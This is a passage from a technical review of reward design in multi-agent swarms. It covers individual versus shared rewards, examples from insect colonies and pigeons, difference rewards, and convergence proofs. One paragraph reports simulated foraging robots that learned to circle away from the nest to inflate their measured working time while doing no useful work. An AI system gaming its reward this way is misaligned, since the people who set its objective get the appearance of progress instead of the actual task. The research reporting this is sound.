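Sun and colleagues list fireflies, fish, birds and rippled sand dunes as examples of self-organisation. A grain of sand has no reward, so the argument cannot apply to all self-organising systems. It may not apply to simple robots and animals either, if they only follow rules.

Researchers can infer a reward function even for agents that do not maximise one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) start from recorded behaviour and look for a reward function that would make it optimal. They tested their method on the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking in which each particle turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, with some random error. The particles follow this rule without maximising anything, and Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no "true" reward. The method still produced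 a reward function from the simulated tracks of 200 particles. This function favours alignment with neighbours, and agents trained with it flocked much as the particles did.

In this experiment, the researchers chose to define the reward function for the individual particle. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For instance, a constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour, and it is the same for all agents.

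The other system that Šošić and colleagues tested is a less trivial example. It is a grid of 10,000 atoms whose spins point up or down, and each atom adopts the majority spin of its 24 nearest neighbours. An atom's energy is the number of neighbours with the opposite spin, and the system's energy is the sum over all atoms. If an atom with 14 opposite-spin neighbours is the only one to flip, its own energy falls from 14 to 10. The energy of each of those 14 neighbours falls by 1 and that of each of the other 10 rises by 1, so the system's energy falls by 8 in total. The flip reduces both energies, so an observer could not tell from it which one the atom was minimising.

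Unlike particles, animals follow rules shaped by natural selection. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, a useful approximation is that organisms appear designed to maximise their fitness, including their effects on the reproduction of relatives. A biologist can use fitness as an objective to judge an ant's behaviour, even though the ant does not have to calculate its fitness or receive it as a signal.

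A model with rewards and a model with rules can therefore describe the same animal. Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, took a two-player foraging game with complex optimal strategies and simulated a pair of foragers that followed a much simpler rule approximating those strategies. The rule describes how an animal might produce the behaviour, and the game explains why that behaviour benefits the animal.

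Biologists disagree about how far to trust the approximation. *The inclusive fitness controversy* argues that natural selection does not reliably produce optimal behaviour, because its success depends on factors such as a stable environment and the genetics of the trait. Biologists can also misidentify the purpose of a behaviour. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat eggs laid by other workers, which looks like a way to stop those workers from reproducing. But workers in this species are very unlikely to lay eggs while the colony has a fertile queen. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that they may instead follow a rule to destroy unfamiliar eggs.

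### Private interests in animal groups

If fitness is the standard, biologists can investigate whether the members of a swarm have conflicting interests. W. D. Hamilton's theory of the *selfish herd* holds that animals under threat form a compact group because each moves towards the centre to reduce its own risk, at the expense of those left at the edge. *Solving the shepherding problem* reports that sheep are strongly attracted to the centre of their flock when a sheepdog approaches. *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds* lists fish, fiddler crabs and seals among the other animals that researchers have linked to the theory.

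Pigeons appear to behave differently. For *Absence of “selfish herd” dynamics in bird flocks under threat*, Sankey, Storms and colleagues (2021) fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers and chased them with a remote-controlled model falcon. They compared 27 chased flights with 16 undisturbed ones, using flocks of 8 to 10 birds and of 27 to 34. The chased pigeons turned away from the falcon's direction of flight, but in both small and large flocks they were no more attracted to the centre than undisturbed pigeons were.

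Sankey and colleagues suggest that each pigeon gains more by flying in the same direction as its neighbours. An aligned flock is faster, and a bird that has not seen the falcon can escape by following one that has. They consider other explanations, such as the difficulty of tracking neighbours and a predator at once. Fear of collisions seems less likely, because the result did not change after they excluded moments when the birds were very close together. They suspect that fish tanks and enclosed fields may have encouraged crowding in earlier studies of fish and sheep.

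Even if Sankey and colleagues are right, their result does not show that pigeons have a shared reward. Each pigeon may care only about its own escape and stay aligned because that is safest for it. When the falcon came very close, pigeons often left the flock. *Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks* (Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2022) uses GPS tracks of pigeons under attack to build a model from behavioural rules, so researchers can also study these escapes without deciding what the birds want.

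Insect colonies provide clearer evidence of conflict. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) compares honeybees with *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees. Honeybee workers control which female larvae become queens by feeding them differently, and only about 1 in 10,000 does. *Melipona* larvae all grow in cells of the same size and determine their own caste. About 10% become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill or drive out most of them. A larva that becomes a queen has a chance of inheriting a new colony, but each surplus queen leaves the existing colony with one fewer worker.

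Ferreira and colleagues calculate the cost from the daily growth rate of the worker population:

$$\rho(g) = b f (1 - m)(1 - g) - \mu.$$

Here $b$ is the number of brood cells that each worker builds per day, $f$ is the proportion of the queen's eggs that are female, $m$ is the proportion of her eggs that workers replace with their own, $g$ is the proportion of female larvae that become queens and $\mu$ is the workers' daily death rate. The rate at which a colony can split to form new colonies is proportional to $\rho$. With average values for *Melipona*, this rate falls to zero when about 45% of female larvae become queens. In the eight species that Ferreira and colleagues used to test the model, an average of 8.4% became queens, which by this formula reduces the number of new colonies a colony can form by about 18%. Under the model, natural selection should lead to about 10% becoming queens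 when larvae choose their own caste.

Workers also have a private interest in reproducing. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers may destroy these eggs or attack workers about to lay them, which biologists call *policing*. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) surveyed 50 species whose workers have functional ovaries. In 72% of them, workers produced less than 10% of the males.

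Relatedness does not fully explain this restraint. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to another worker's sons than to the queen's, so we might expect workers to tolerate each other's eggs. Relatedness favoured workers' sons in 43 of the species, but workers still produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of these. Hammond and Keller conclude that the harm worker reproduction does to the whole colony must be an important reason for policing. Policing is needed only because workers have a private interest in laying eggs, but where it works, the colony behaves much as a team would.

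Kinship brings the interests of colony members closer together. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* defines an animal's inclusive fitness as its own reproductive success plus its effects on others' success, weighted by how closely they are related. Suppose that the gains at the nest entrance measure reproductive success. Yielding then costs a forager 1 and brings the other 2, so it pays if their relatedness $k$ satisfies

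$$2k > 1, \quad \text{that is, } k > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Workers in a fire ant nest with one queen are full sisters with a relatedness of 0.75, so they should yield to each other. *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant* describes their genetic interests as closely aligned. In nests with several queens, the daughters of different queens are almost unrelated, so they should push rather than yield. The foragers' rewards become identical only at a relatedness of 1, as among clones.

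A colony can also have a single interest without consisting of clones. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) proves that biologists can treat an insect colony as one fitness-maximising agent if a single queen does all the reproducing. Since the workers have no offspring, natural selection acts between colonies but not within them. The result holds whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's behaviour. However, selection can improve the workers' contribution only if they are related to the queen.

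A researcher could model the members of such a colony as separate agents that all receive the colony's reproductive success as their reward, which would make the model a Dec-POMDP. But Twyman and Gardner point out that colonies in which one queen monopolises reproduction are rare and have been described only in some stingless bees and ants. If workers can lay eggs or there are several queens, selection also acts within the colony and the proof no longer applies. Individual rewards therefore describe most, but not all, insect colonies better than a shared reward does.

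### Describing a swarm and designing one

The biological evidence is relevant to describing agents that already have interests. A robot has no interests until someone gives it a reward, so whether ants have conflicting interests does not determine which reward an engineer should give the robots in a swarm.

Sun and colleagues defend the POSG as a description of natural swarms, but the agents they build are identical robots that follow one policy and receive rewards chosen by the researchers. They reward only the robot that finds a target because, they report, this produces good cooperation without the extra work on credit assignment that a Dec-POMDP would require. This is a practical reason to use individual rewards as a training signal, whether or not the robots have interests of their own.

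Sun and colleagues measure training progress by the mean of all agents' total rewards. They chose the mean to compare swarms of different sizes, but it is also a single measure of how well the whole swarm does. Maximising it would be a Dec-POMDP objective.

### The objection from summed rewards

Even if agents start with individual rewards, a designer can add them up and give the sum to every agent:

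$$R(s, \vec{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(s, \vec{a}).$$

Replacing the individual rewards with their sum turns the POSG into a Dec-POMDP with the same agents, states, actions and observations. The value of a joint policy is then the social welfare $W(\pi)$. At the nest entrance, the shared reward is 4 if both foragers yield, 3 if only one pushes and 2 if both push, so the optimal joint policy is for both to yield. The sum already includes every member's private benefit, so the designer does not need to model a balance between private benefit and the swarm's. Kaminka similarly builds the collective reward of a robot swarm from the time each robot spends working.

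The objection holds for a designer who controls all the agents and wants the highest total reward, but it does not show that a Dec-POMDP describes agents with their own interests. Summing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma would also turn it into a team problem whose solution is mutual silence, which is a poor prediction of what two self-interested prisoners will do.

A sum also doesn't show how the gains are divided. Suppose the two foragers meet ten times, and each time one pushes and the other yields. Their total gain is 30 whether one forager always pushes and gets everything or they take turns and get 15 each. This is a problem with using a plain sum rather than with sharing a reward. A designer who cares about the division could have the state record each forager's total so far, and give both a reward at the end equal to the smaller total.

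A more serious difficulty is that the agents may not comply. If $\pi^*$ maximises the sum, the most that agent $i$ can gain by departing from it is

$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi^*_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^*).$$

At the nest entrance the gain is $3 - 2 = 1$, because a forager gets 3 by pushing while the other yields. The gain cannot be calculated from the Dec-POMDP alone, which contains only the sum of the individual rewards. This matters if the agents can pursue interests that the designer cannot change, but not if they are robots that only carry out the designer's program. Both honeybee and *Melipona* colonies would do best with few new queens, but the workers control the larvae's caste only in honeybees.

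Adding rewards also assumes that they have a common scale, because rescaling one agent's reward can change which joint policy has the highest sum. For robots of the same kind, working time or items delivered can provide a common scale. For agents with separate interests, someone has to decide how much each agent's gain should count, because their individual rewards do not determine this.

### Agents with different owners

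Compliance and a common scale are particularly difficult when a swarm's members belong to different owners. *Graph Attention Multi-Agent Fleet Autonomy for Advanced Air Mobility* (Fernando, Senanayake and colleagues, 2023) models delivery drones as a POSG because commercial vehicles, like taxis, seek revenue for themselves. Each drone chooses a depot, which assigns it a parcel. The drone then earns a fare that depends on the distance and the size of the load. Once a drone takes a parcel, no other drone can earn that fare.

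If one company owns all the drones, it can add up the fares and treat the fleet as a team. If the drones belong to competing companies, no company can make another's drone give up a profitable job to raise total fares. Each company's drones may form a team with a shared reward, while the companies' rewards differ. A POSG can represent this, but a Dec-POMDP with summed rewards leaves out the competition.

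A researcher who models agents as self-interested can still judge them by what the group achieves. Fernando and colleagues evaluate their drones by the reward of the whole fleet and the proportion of requests it fulfils. They also train the drones with shared policy parameters, which separate companies might not agree to share.

### The swarMDP

Many artificial swarms consist of identical robots with one owner. Šošić and colleagues designed the *swarMDP* for such groups. They assume that the agents are interchangeable and that each observes only its surroundings. They say that a Dec-POMDP can in principle describe any such system, and present the swarMDP as a special type of Dec-POMDP that makes the agents' symmetry explicit.

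However, the swarMDP does not have a shared reward in the strict sense. All agents have the same reward rule $R$, but each agent applies it to its own observation. If $\xi_i(s)$ is what agent $i$ observes in state $s$, then its reward is

$$R_i(s) = R(\xi_i(s)).$$

In the flocking example, a particle aligned with its neighbours gets a high reward, while a misaligned particle elsewhere gets a low one. These individual rewards make the model a POSG by the usual definition.

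Symmetry nevertheless removes one source of disagreement. If two agents swap places, they also swap observations and expected rewards. Šošić and colleagues prove that when the starting positions favour no agent and all agents follow the same policy $\pi$, every agent has the same expected total reward. This total is also equal to the group's mean:

$$V_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j(\pi).$$

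The same common policy is therefore best for every agent. A designer who requires all agents to use the same policy can replace the individual rewards with their mean, which gives a Dec-POMDP with the same ranking of common policies.

Despite this agreement, an agent may choose not to follow the best common policy. The foragers at the nest entrance are interchangeable too. If both yield with probability $p$, each has an expected gain of $1 + p$, so the best common policy is always to yield. But when each forager counts only its own gain, its best response is to push. Šošić and colleagues' learning method is designed to find a common policy that is each agent's best response when all the others follow it, which is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. At the nest entrance, the only such policy is to push.

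*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) uses a later version of the swarMDP in which one global reward function represents the swarm's cooperative task. The agents are still identical, follow the same policy and observe only part of the state, but the shared reward makes this version a Dec-POMDP. So identical agents can have either individual rewards or a shared one.

### How far the argument holds

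The premise about decentralisation and local information is true, but it fits both models equally well. The premise that members have unequal rewards is false for sand dunes, which have no rewards. It is a reasonable description of most animal groups, provided that fitness counts as the reward. It is true of a robot swarm only if the designer gives the robots unequal rewards.

The premise that members must balance the swarm's benefit against their own holds only when the two conflict. *Melipona* larvae face such a conflict when they develop into queens or workers, but pigeons under attack may not, at least until the falcon is very close. The premise about the Dec-POMDP's collective reward is correct, but that reward can include the sum of all private benefits.

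The conclusion that individual rewards are necessary therefore holds for swarms whose members have separate interests that no designer can replace, such as most insect colonies and drones with competing owners. It does not hold for self-organising systems in general, because an engineer who controls every robot and wants only the best result for the group can express that goal exactly in a Dec-POMDP.

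## Individual rewards designed to serve a shared goal

A Dec-POMDP can express the goal of a robot swarm exactly, but a robot that learns while it works also needs a reward it can measure. In Kaminka's account of cooperative swarms, this need is the only reason to give the robots individual rewards, because they have no interests apart from the swarm's goal.

### A team that cannot see its own result

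In the team game that Kaminka describes, a forager that backs away from a crowded nest entrance does not act against its own interest, even though it loses working time. Its reward is the swarm's reward, and it has no separate private benefit.

The forager lacks the information to decide whether to back off, which depends on whether the other robots are carrying food, how close they are to dropping it off and what is happening out of its sight. Hartman's master's thesis, *Swarming Bandits* (2022), which Kaminka supervised, illustrates the problem with football. A player with the ball can shoot and score with probability 0.1, or pass to a teammate who is certain to score. Passing is better for the team, but a player who can count only its own goals expects 0.1 goals from shooting and none from passing, so it will shoot even if its only purpose is to help the team win.

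Kaminka's model is therefore compatible with Sun and colleagues' observation that collaborating agents have unequal rewards. The robots' rewards differ because each robot measures something different, so the difference does not imply that they have separate interests.

### Credit assignment

Broadcasting the swarm's total to every robot would give the robots the right objective but a poor signal to learn from. Suppose that 100 foraging robots each bring back an item on half of their trips, and that one of them tries a new route that raises its success rate to 70%. If it counts its own deliveries, it needs about 50 trips on each route before the difference is twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. If it sees only the swarm's total, random variation in the other 99 robots' deliveries obscures the difference, and it needs about 5,000 trips on each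 route.

Working out how much each agent contributed to a group result is called *credit assignment*. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that a shared reward is often a poor choice for learning agents because it makes credit assignment difficult and requires central communication. Rewarding a foraging robot for its own deliveries gives it a much clearer signal, but leaves out its effects on others, such as the robots it blocks on the way. The designer needs a reward that responds clearly to the robot's own behaviour and rises whenever that behaviour improves the group's result.

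### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* is the group's result minus what it would have been without a given agent, or with that agent following a default policy. If $G(\pi)$ is the expected group result under joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_i^0$ is agent $i$'s default policy, then

$$D_i(\pi) = G(\pi) - G(\pi_i^0, \pi_{-i}).$$

Kaminka credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. They called one version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world as it is with one where the agent never existed.

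The group's result is a potential function for these rewards. To prove this, suppose that agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while all the others keep their policies. Its difference reward changes by

$$\begin{aligned} D_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - D_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) &= \left[G(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - G(\pi_i^0, \pi_{-i})\right] - \left[G(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - G(\pi_i^0, \pi_{-i})\right] \\ &= G(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - G(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}). \end{aligned}$$

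The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's result. Researchers call such a reward *aligned*.

The proof works for any subtracted term that the agent cannot influence, and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines difference rewards this broadly. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* notes that the designer can choose a default action other than inactivity, or subtract the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents learn most easily from the version with the average, but the wonderful life utility is easier to compute and is usually still far easier to learn from than a shared reward. In the 100-forager example, the deliveries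 of the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel if the new route does not affect them.

A game with difference rewards is a POSG, since the agents' rewards usually differ. But every agent has the same best responses as it would with $G$ as a shared reward, so the equilibria are also the same, including suboptimal ones such as two foragers meeting at the poorer of two feeding sites. Kaminka's statement that agents who all receive the collective reward will reach an equilibrium that maximises it is therefore too strong. Hartman proves only that a joint strategy with the highest collective reward is an equilibrium, which does not rule out equilibria with lower collective rewards.

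Wolpert and Tumer's main application was data networks, in which each router usually sends its packets along the path that is quickest for those packets. They use a traffic example, Braess' paradox, to show how such choices can make everyone worse off. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each with a narrow road and a wide road. A narrow road takes each driver $10x$ units of time when $x$ drivers use it, and a wide road takes $50 + x$. With three drivers on each route, every trip takes $30 + 53 = 83$, for a total of 498. A new link then opens, which takes $10 + x$ and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to use it has a trip of $40 + 11 + 30 = 81$ and so saves 2, but the total rises to 524. More drivers switch until two are on each of the three routes, and every trip then takes 92.

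With difference rewards, the first driver to switch would lose 26, the amount by which the total cost rises, so the drivers would stay evenly split between the old routes. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher with the usual shortest-path routing than with algorithms based on their theory. One of these algorithms almost always avoided the paradox even though it had to learn the costs from experience.

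### Effects that last longer than one step

The cancellation in the proof can fail if the designer calculates the difference reward separately for each step. Suppose a robot can stand in a doorway or beside it. The other robots deliver two items at every step when the doorway is clear and none when the robot blocks it. The default action is to stay put, so staying put always earns the robot 0, moving out of the doorway earns it $2 - 0 = 2$, and moving in earns it $0 - 2 = -2$.

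A robot that starts in the doorway earns 2 in total whether it moves out at the first step or the hundredth, although over 100 steps the swarm delivers 200 items if the robot moves at the first step and 2 if it waits until the last. The two policies earn the same because the term subtracted at each step depends on the robot's position, which results from its own earlier actions.

The designer can avoid this problem by comparing whole runs. If the robot never left the doorway, the swarm would make 0 deliveries, so the difference reward is 200 for moving out immediately and 2 for moving out at the end. Wolpert and Tumer account for such delayed effects using what they call effect sets.

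### Two potential functions for the same doorway

A potential function does not guarantee that agents who pursue their own rewards will serve the shared goal. Kaminka writes that in any game with a potential function, such agents reach an equilibrium that also maximises the rewards of others, but the two foragers who can yield or push at a nest entrance are a counterexample. When each forager counts only its own gain, switching from yielding to pushing always raises that gain by 1, so the number of foragers who push is a potential function. This number is highest when both push, which gives the lowest total gain.

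A difference reward replaces this potential function with the total gain. Suppose each forager's gain in the original example is its number of deliveries, the group's result is the total, and a forager alone at the entrance delivers 3. Each forager's difference reward is then the total minus 3.

| First forager, second forager | Own deliveries | Number who push | Total deliveries | Difference rewards |
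|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields, yields | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 1, 1 |
| Yields, pushes | 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Pushes, yields | 3, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Pushes, pushes | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | −1, −1 |

Yielding now earns a forager 1 more than pushing, whatever the other does. Each forager still maximises only its own reward, but the only equilibrium is for both to yield. The number of deliveries by a lone forager does not affect this result, because it lowers the rewards for yielding and pushing by the same amount.

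### Kaminka's reward based on time

To calculate these rewards, a forager would need to know the total number of deliveries. Kaminka replaces deliveries with time, which every robot can measure with its own clock.

The model divides a robot's activity into stages. Each stage begins when robots are about to collide. Robot $i$ spends a time $C_i$ avoiding the collision and then a time $P_i$ working undisturbed, until the next collision starts a new stage. Kaminka assumes that all the robots take part in every collision, so $C_i + P_i$ is the same for all of them and equals the length of the stage, $\tau$. The swarm's reward for a stage is

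$$R = \sum_{i} \left(\beta_i P_i - \alpha_i C_i\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the value of a unit of working time and $\alpha_i$ is the cost of a unit of avoidance time.

The robots aim for a high average reward per unit of time, not per collision. Hartman compares two swarms that both work for 9 minutes after every collision. The first takes 1 minute to resolve a collision and the second takes 5. In half an hour, each robot in the first swarm works for 27 minutes, while each robot in the second completes only two stages and works for 18.

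A difference reward also requires an estimate of how the swarm would have done without robot $i$. Kaminka considers two extremes. Robot $i$ may have been the only reason the others could resolve the collision, in which case they would have spent the whole stage in avoidance without it. Or it may have caused the collision, in which case they would have worked for the whole stage. Kaminka's text uses the label "benefactor" first for one of these assumptions and later for the other, but the equations use the second, in which robot $i$ caused the collision. Without it, every other robot $j$ would have earned $\beta_j \tau = \beta_j (P_j + C_j)$, and robot $i$ itself would have contributed nothing. The difference reward is therefore

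$$\begin{aligned} \Delta_i &= \beta_i P_i - \alpha_i C_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\beta_j P_j - \alpha_j C_j\right) - \sum_{j \ne i} \beta_j \left(P_j + C_j\right) \\ &= \beta_i P_i - \alpha_i C_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\alpha_j + \beta_j\right) C_j. \end{aligned}$$

The robot's reward is its own net gain minus a penalty for the others' delays. The penalty is $\alpha_j + \beta_j$ for each second that robot $j$ is delayed, because avoidance itself reduces robot $j$'s gain and robot $j$ also loses a second of work.

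The subtracted term depends on the length of the stage, which robot $i$ may be able to influence, so it does not always cancel within a single stage. It does cancel in the long run. The lengths of all stages add up to the total running time $T$, so the subtracted terms average exactly $\beta_j$ per unit of time for each other robot, regardless of how the robots behave:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{stages}} \Delta_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{stages}} R - \sum_{j \ne i} \beta_j.$$

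Robot $i$'s average difference reward is thus the swarm's average reward minus a constant. If the robots could measure each other's delays, the reward would be aligned.

### Estimating the others' delays

The robots cannot measure each other's delays, so Kaminka makes three approximations. All robots have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each robot uses its own average avoidance time from earlier stages, $\bar{C}_i$, as an estimate of every other robot's delay. And it counts only the robots it can sense, so that $n$ is the number of robots nearby, including itself. The final reward is

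$$\Delta_i \approx \beta P_i - \alpha C_i - (n - 1)(\alpha + \beta)\,\bar{C}_i.$$

Suppose that $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and that three robots meet at the nest entrance in a stage that lasts 60 seconds. If one robot pushes through, it spends 5 seconds on avoidance and 55 on work, while each of the others loses 20 seconds. If it backs off, it loses 15 seconds and each of the others loses 8. The table shows the resulting rewards. The last two rows cover two cases because it is unclear from Kaminka's formula whether the robot keeps a separate average for each action.

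| Reward | Push | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own working time minus avoidance time | 50 | 30 |
| The whole swarm's reward | 90 | 118 |
| Difference reward with the others' actual delays | −30 | −2 |
| Estimated difference reward, with one average of 10 seconds | 10 | −10 |
| Estimated difference reward, with a separate average for each action | 30 | −30 |

With the actual delays, backing off scores 28 higher than pushing, which equals the gain to the swarm. With either estimate, pushing scores higher. The margin is 20 with a single average, the same as if the robot ignored the others. It is 60 with separate averages, because the robot's own quick exit counts in the formula as evidence that the others also got away quickly.

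The estimate is therefore not aligned when one robot's quick exit delays another, which is the situation Kaminka uses to show why selfish rewards fail. It works when the robots' delays rise and fall together. If three robots meet in the open and all get clear in 5 seconds after one action and in 15 seconds after another, separate averages give the correct difference reward. Kaminka acknowledges that using a robot's own average has no formal basis, and reports that experiments comparing it with other estimates, such as the minimum or maximum, were largely inconclusive.

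Hartman's earlier version has a similar weakness. It counts only working time, and its reward is $P_i - (n-1)\bar{P}_i$, where $\bar{P}_i$ is the robot's average working time after the same action. If a robot always meets one other robot, this reward averages zero for every action, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. If it always meets two, actions that free up more working time earn less on average. In Hartman's simulations, robots with this reward nevertheless collected more items than robots with any of six alternatives, one of which was the robot's own working time. A reward can therefore work well in experiments without being aligned, perhaps because it affects how robots learn as well as which behaviour it favours.

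### Experiments with foraging robots

Kaminka and colleagues have tested rewards of this kind for about 15 years, on real robots collecting cans or searching for objects, and in simulations, including one of a warehouse. The robots learn only how to respond to an imminent collision and do not communicate. In most experiments, they choose among complete collision-avoidance algorithms written by engineers. Kaminka reports that swarms that learned this way consistently did better than swarms with manually tuned methods.

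In the early experiments, each robot had a selfish reward for reducing the share of its time that it spent on collisions, $C/(C + P)$. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, found that this often led robots to reduce their own collision time at the expense of others, so the swarm did worse. They derived a difference reward from the same measure, and it improved results with both simulated and real robots. This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that aligning individual rewards with the shared goal matters in practice, although the robots still had to estimate part of the reward.

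Rewards based on time also worked as well as aligned rewards based on the number of items collected, and sometimes better. Kaminka suggests that time is a finer measure. A robot learns something about its working time after every collision, but may avoid several collisions before it next delivers an item.

The robots were physically identical and used the same reward rule, but in the great majority of these experiments the swarm divided into groups that each relied on a different avoidance algorithm. Kaminka and Douchan report that swarms achieved their best results when members specialised in this way. A shared goal can thus require different behaviour from different members, as on the broadcast channel.

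Other failures came from using working time as a substitute for deliveries. Some of Hartman's robots learned to walk in circles at a fixed distance from each other, well away from the food and the nest, where most collisions happened. Their working time was high, but they did no useful work. Some avoidance actions also left a robot facing away from the nest, so it gained working time but had further to travel. These failures would remain even if every robot knew the others' times exactly, because the swarm's total working time is the wrong objective in these cases.

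### A learner for robots with little memory

Shtossel and Kaminka addressed a practical limit on all these methods, the small memory of swarm robots. Popular models have between 2 and 192 kilobytes. Their simulated robots have eight sensors, each detecting whether another robot is close in its direction. This gives $2^8 = 256$ possible situations, and a standard learner has to store values for each. If every sensor also recorded which of eight directions the other robot was heading in, there would be $9^8$ situations, or about 43 million.

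Shtossel and Kaminka's modular learner instead gives each of the robot's eight sensors its own small learning process with two situations, for a total of 16. Each process recommends a direction, and the robot chooses one at random, with better-supported directions more likely to be chosen. All eight processes then receive the same reward, regardless of which ones deserve the credit. Each robot therefore contains a small version of the problem that difference rewards are meant to solve for the swarm.

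They simulated swarms of 4 to 36 robots in three arenas, with 12 simulated hours of learning followed by a 20-minute test. They compared the modular learner with random choice, learners that stored all 256 situations, and a fixed avoidance method called dynamic window. With the nest in the middle of the arena, all the methods, including random choice, performed about equally for up to 12 robots. In larger swarms the modular learner roughly matched dynamic window, while the R-learner, one of those that stored every situation, did best at high densities. With the nest in a corner, the modular learner again came close to dynamic window, and the R-learner did worse than random choice at low densities. With two nests, the modular learner did better than random choice but worse than dynamic window. The modular method uses much less memory than storing every situation, but in these tests it had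 no clear advantage over a good fixed rule.

Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the difference reward with the selfish reward $P - C$. The R-learner's results became much worse, while the modular learner's stayed about the same. Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this. Neither reward includes measurements of the other robots' delays, so the R-learner cannot have done better with the difference reward because it had better information about those delays. But the estimated difference reward counts nearby robots and penalises delay more heavily in a crowd, which may have helped. The modular learner's results suggest that some swarms can do equally well without an aligned reward.

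### What learning can guarantee

Even a perfectly aligned reward does not ensure that robots learn to act well together. Kaminka knows of no proof that robots learning separately from difference rewards will reach the best equilibrium, and considers this perhaps the most urgent open question about the model. Each robot's rewards change as the others learn, and there may be several equally good equilibria. In Hartman's example, two robots that should each cover a different side of a field may both go to the same one.

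Two papers from 2026 prove weaker results for partially observable games with a potential function. In the algorithm from *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, each agent remembers only its most recent observations and actions. It plays many rounds with a fixed policy, estimates how well each action works after each remembered sequence, and then moves its policy a small step towards the best actions. The steps have to be small because if all agents switched fully to their best responses at once, they could keep cycling through the same policies. The paper proves that at some point during learning, the agents' joint policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and that the computation required does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

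The proof assumes that old information loses its value at a steady rate $\rho$. In a game of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, an agent that remembers $m$ steps then misjudges the value of a joint policy by at most

$$4H^2 (1 - \rho)^{m-1}.$$

With $H = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a memory of 20 steps limits the error to about 0.08, out of a possible total of 100. But an agent with two actions and two observations could encounter about 550 billion sequences of that length, so learning quickly becomes harder as the memory gets longer.

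This guarantee applies only to agents that affect each other through rewards alone, so it does not cover Kaminka's robots, which block each other. It also requires the rewards to have a potential function. Using the shared reward would require every robot to observe the swarm's result during training.

Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, allow agents to affect each other's movements. In their method, every agent repeatedly raises the probability of actions that do better than its current average. They measure progress by the *equilibrium gap*, which is the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. After $T$ updates, the average gap is at most

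$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{aT}}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $a$ is the lowest probability with which an agent chooses its best actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the error due to limited memory. Four times as many updates halve the first term, but only a better memory reduces the second. If agents start with a very low probability of choosing good actions, learning can be slow.

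Yang and Doan tested a related method on three tasks with a shared reward: the tiger problem, the broadcast channel, and a foraging task in which two agents look for one food item on a 4-by-4 grid. On the tiger problem and the broadcast channel, agents that remembered the last two steps did better than agents that reacted only to their latest observation. The agents without memory failed to learn on the channel. In the foraging task, agents with memory learned to move together and collect the food.

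Their guarantee requires agents to pool some of their information and to know exactly how much better or worse each action is than average. In the experiments, each agent's memory included what the other had recently observed. Kaminka's robots have neither kind of information. They also estimate the other robots' delays from their own, so nobody has shown that the swarm's result is a potential function for the rewards they actually learn from.

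## Experiments on search, pursuit and teamwork

Sun and colleagues tested their self-organising robots in a simulated pursuit game. The robots did very well, but only one brief experiment in the study bears on how to distribute rewards. Other researchers compared individual, shared and mixed rewards directly, mostly in 2026, and found that no type was best in every task.

### The pursuit game

In this game, robots chase moving targets on a bounded grid. To capture a target, four robots must surround it. A run ends when the robots have captured every target or after 500 steps. Each robot has the same 11-by-11 view as in the search task. The robots cannot send messages, so they have to form groups of four without communicating about which target to chase.

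Every robot runs the same program, which has three parts. The first part chooses the robot's task. If the robot sees no free target, it searches. Otherwise it picks one of the targets in view at random, with probability proportional to $1/d^4$, where $d$ is the distance in moves. A robot that is 2 moves from one target and 4 from another picks the nearer one 94% of the time. It makes the same calculation for the other robots it can see, to guess which of them will join it. It also remembers captured targets, because otherwise a robot that stepped back from a surrounded target might see only three of the four pursuers and return to help.

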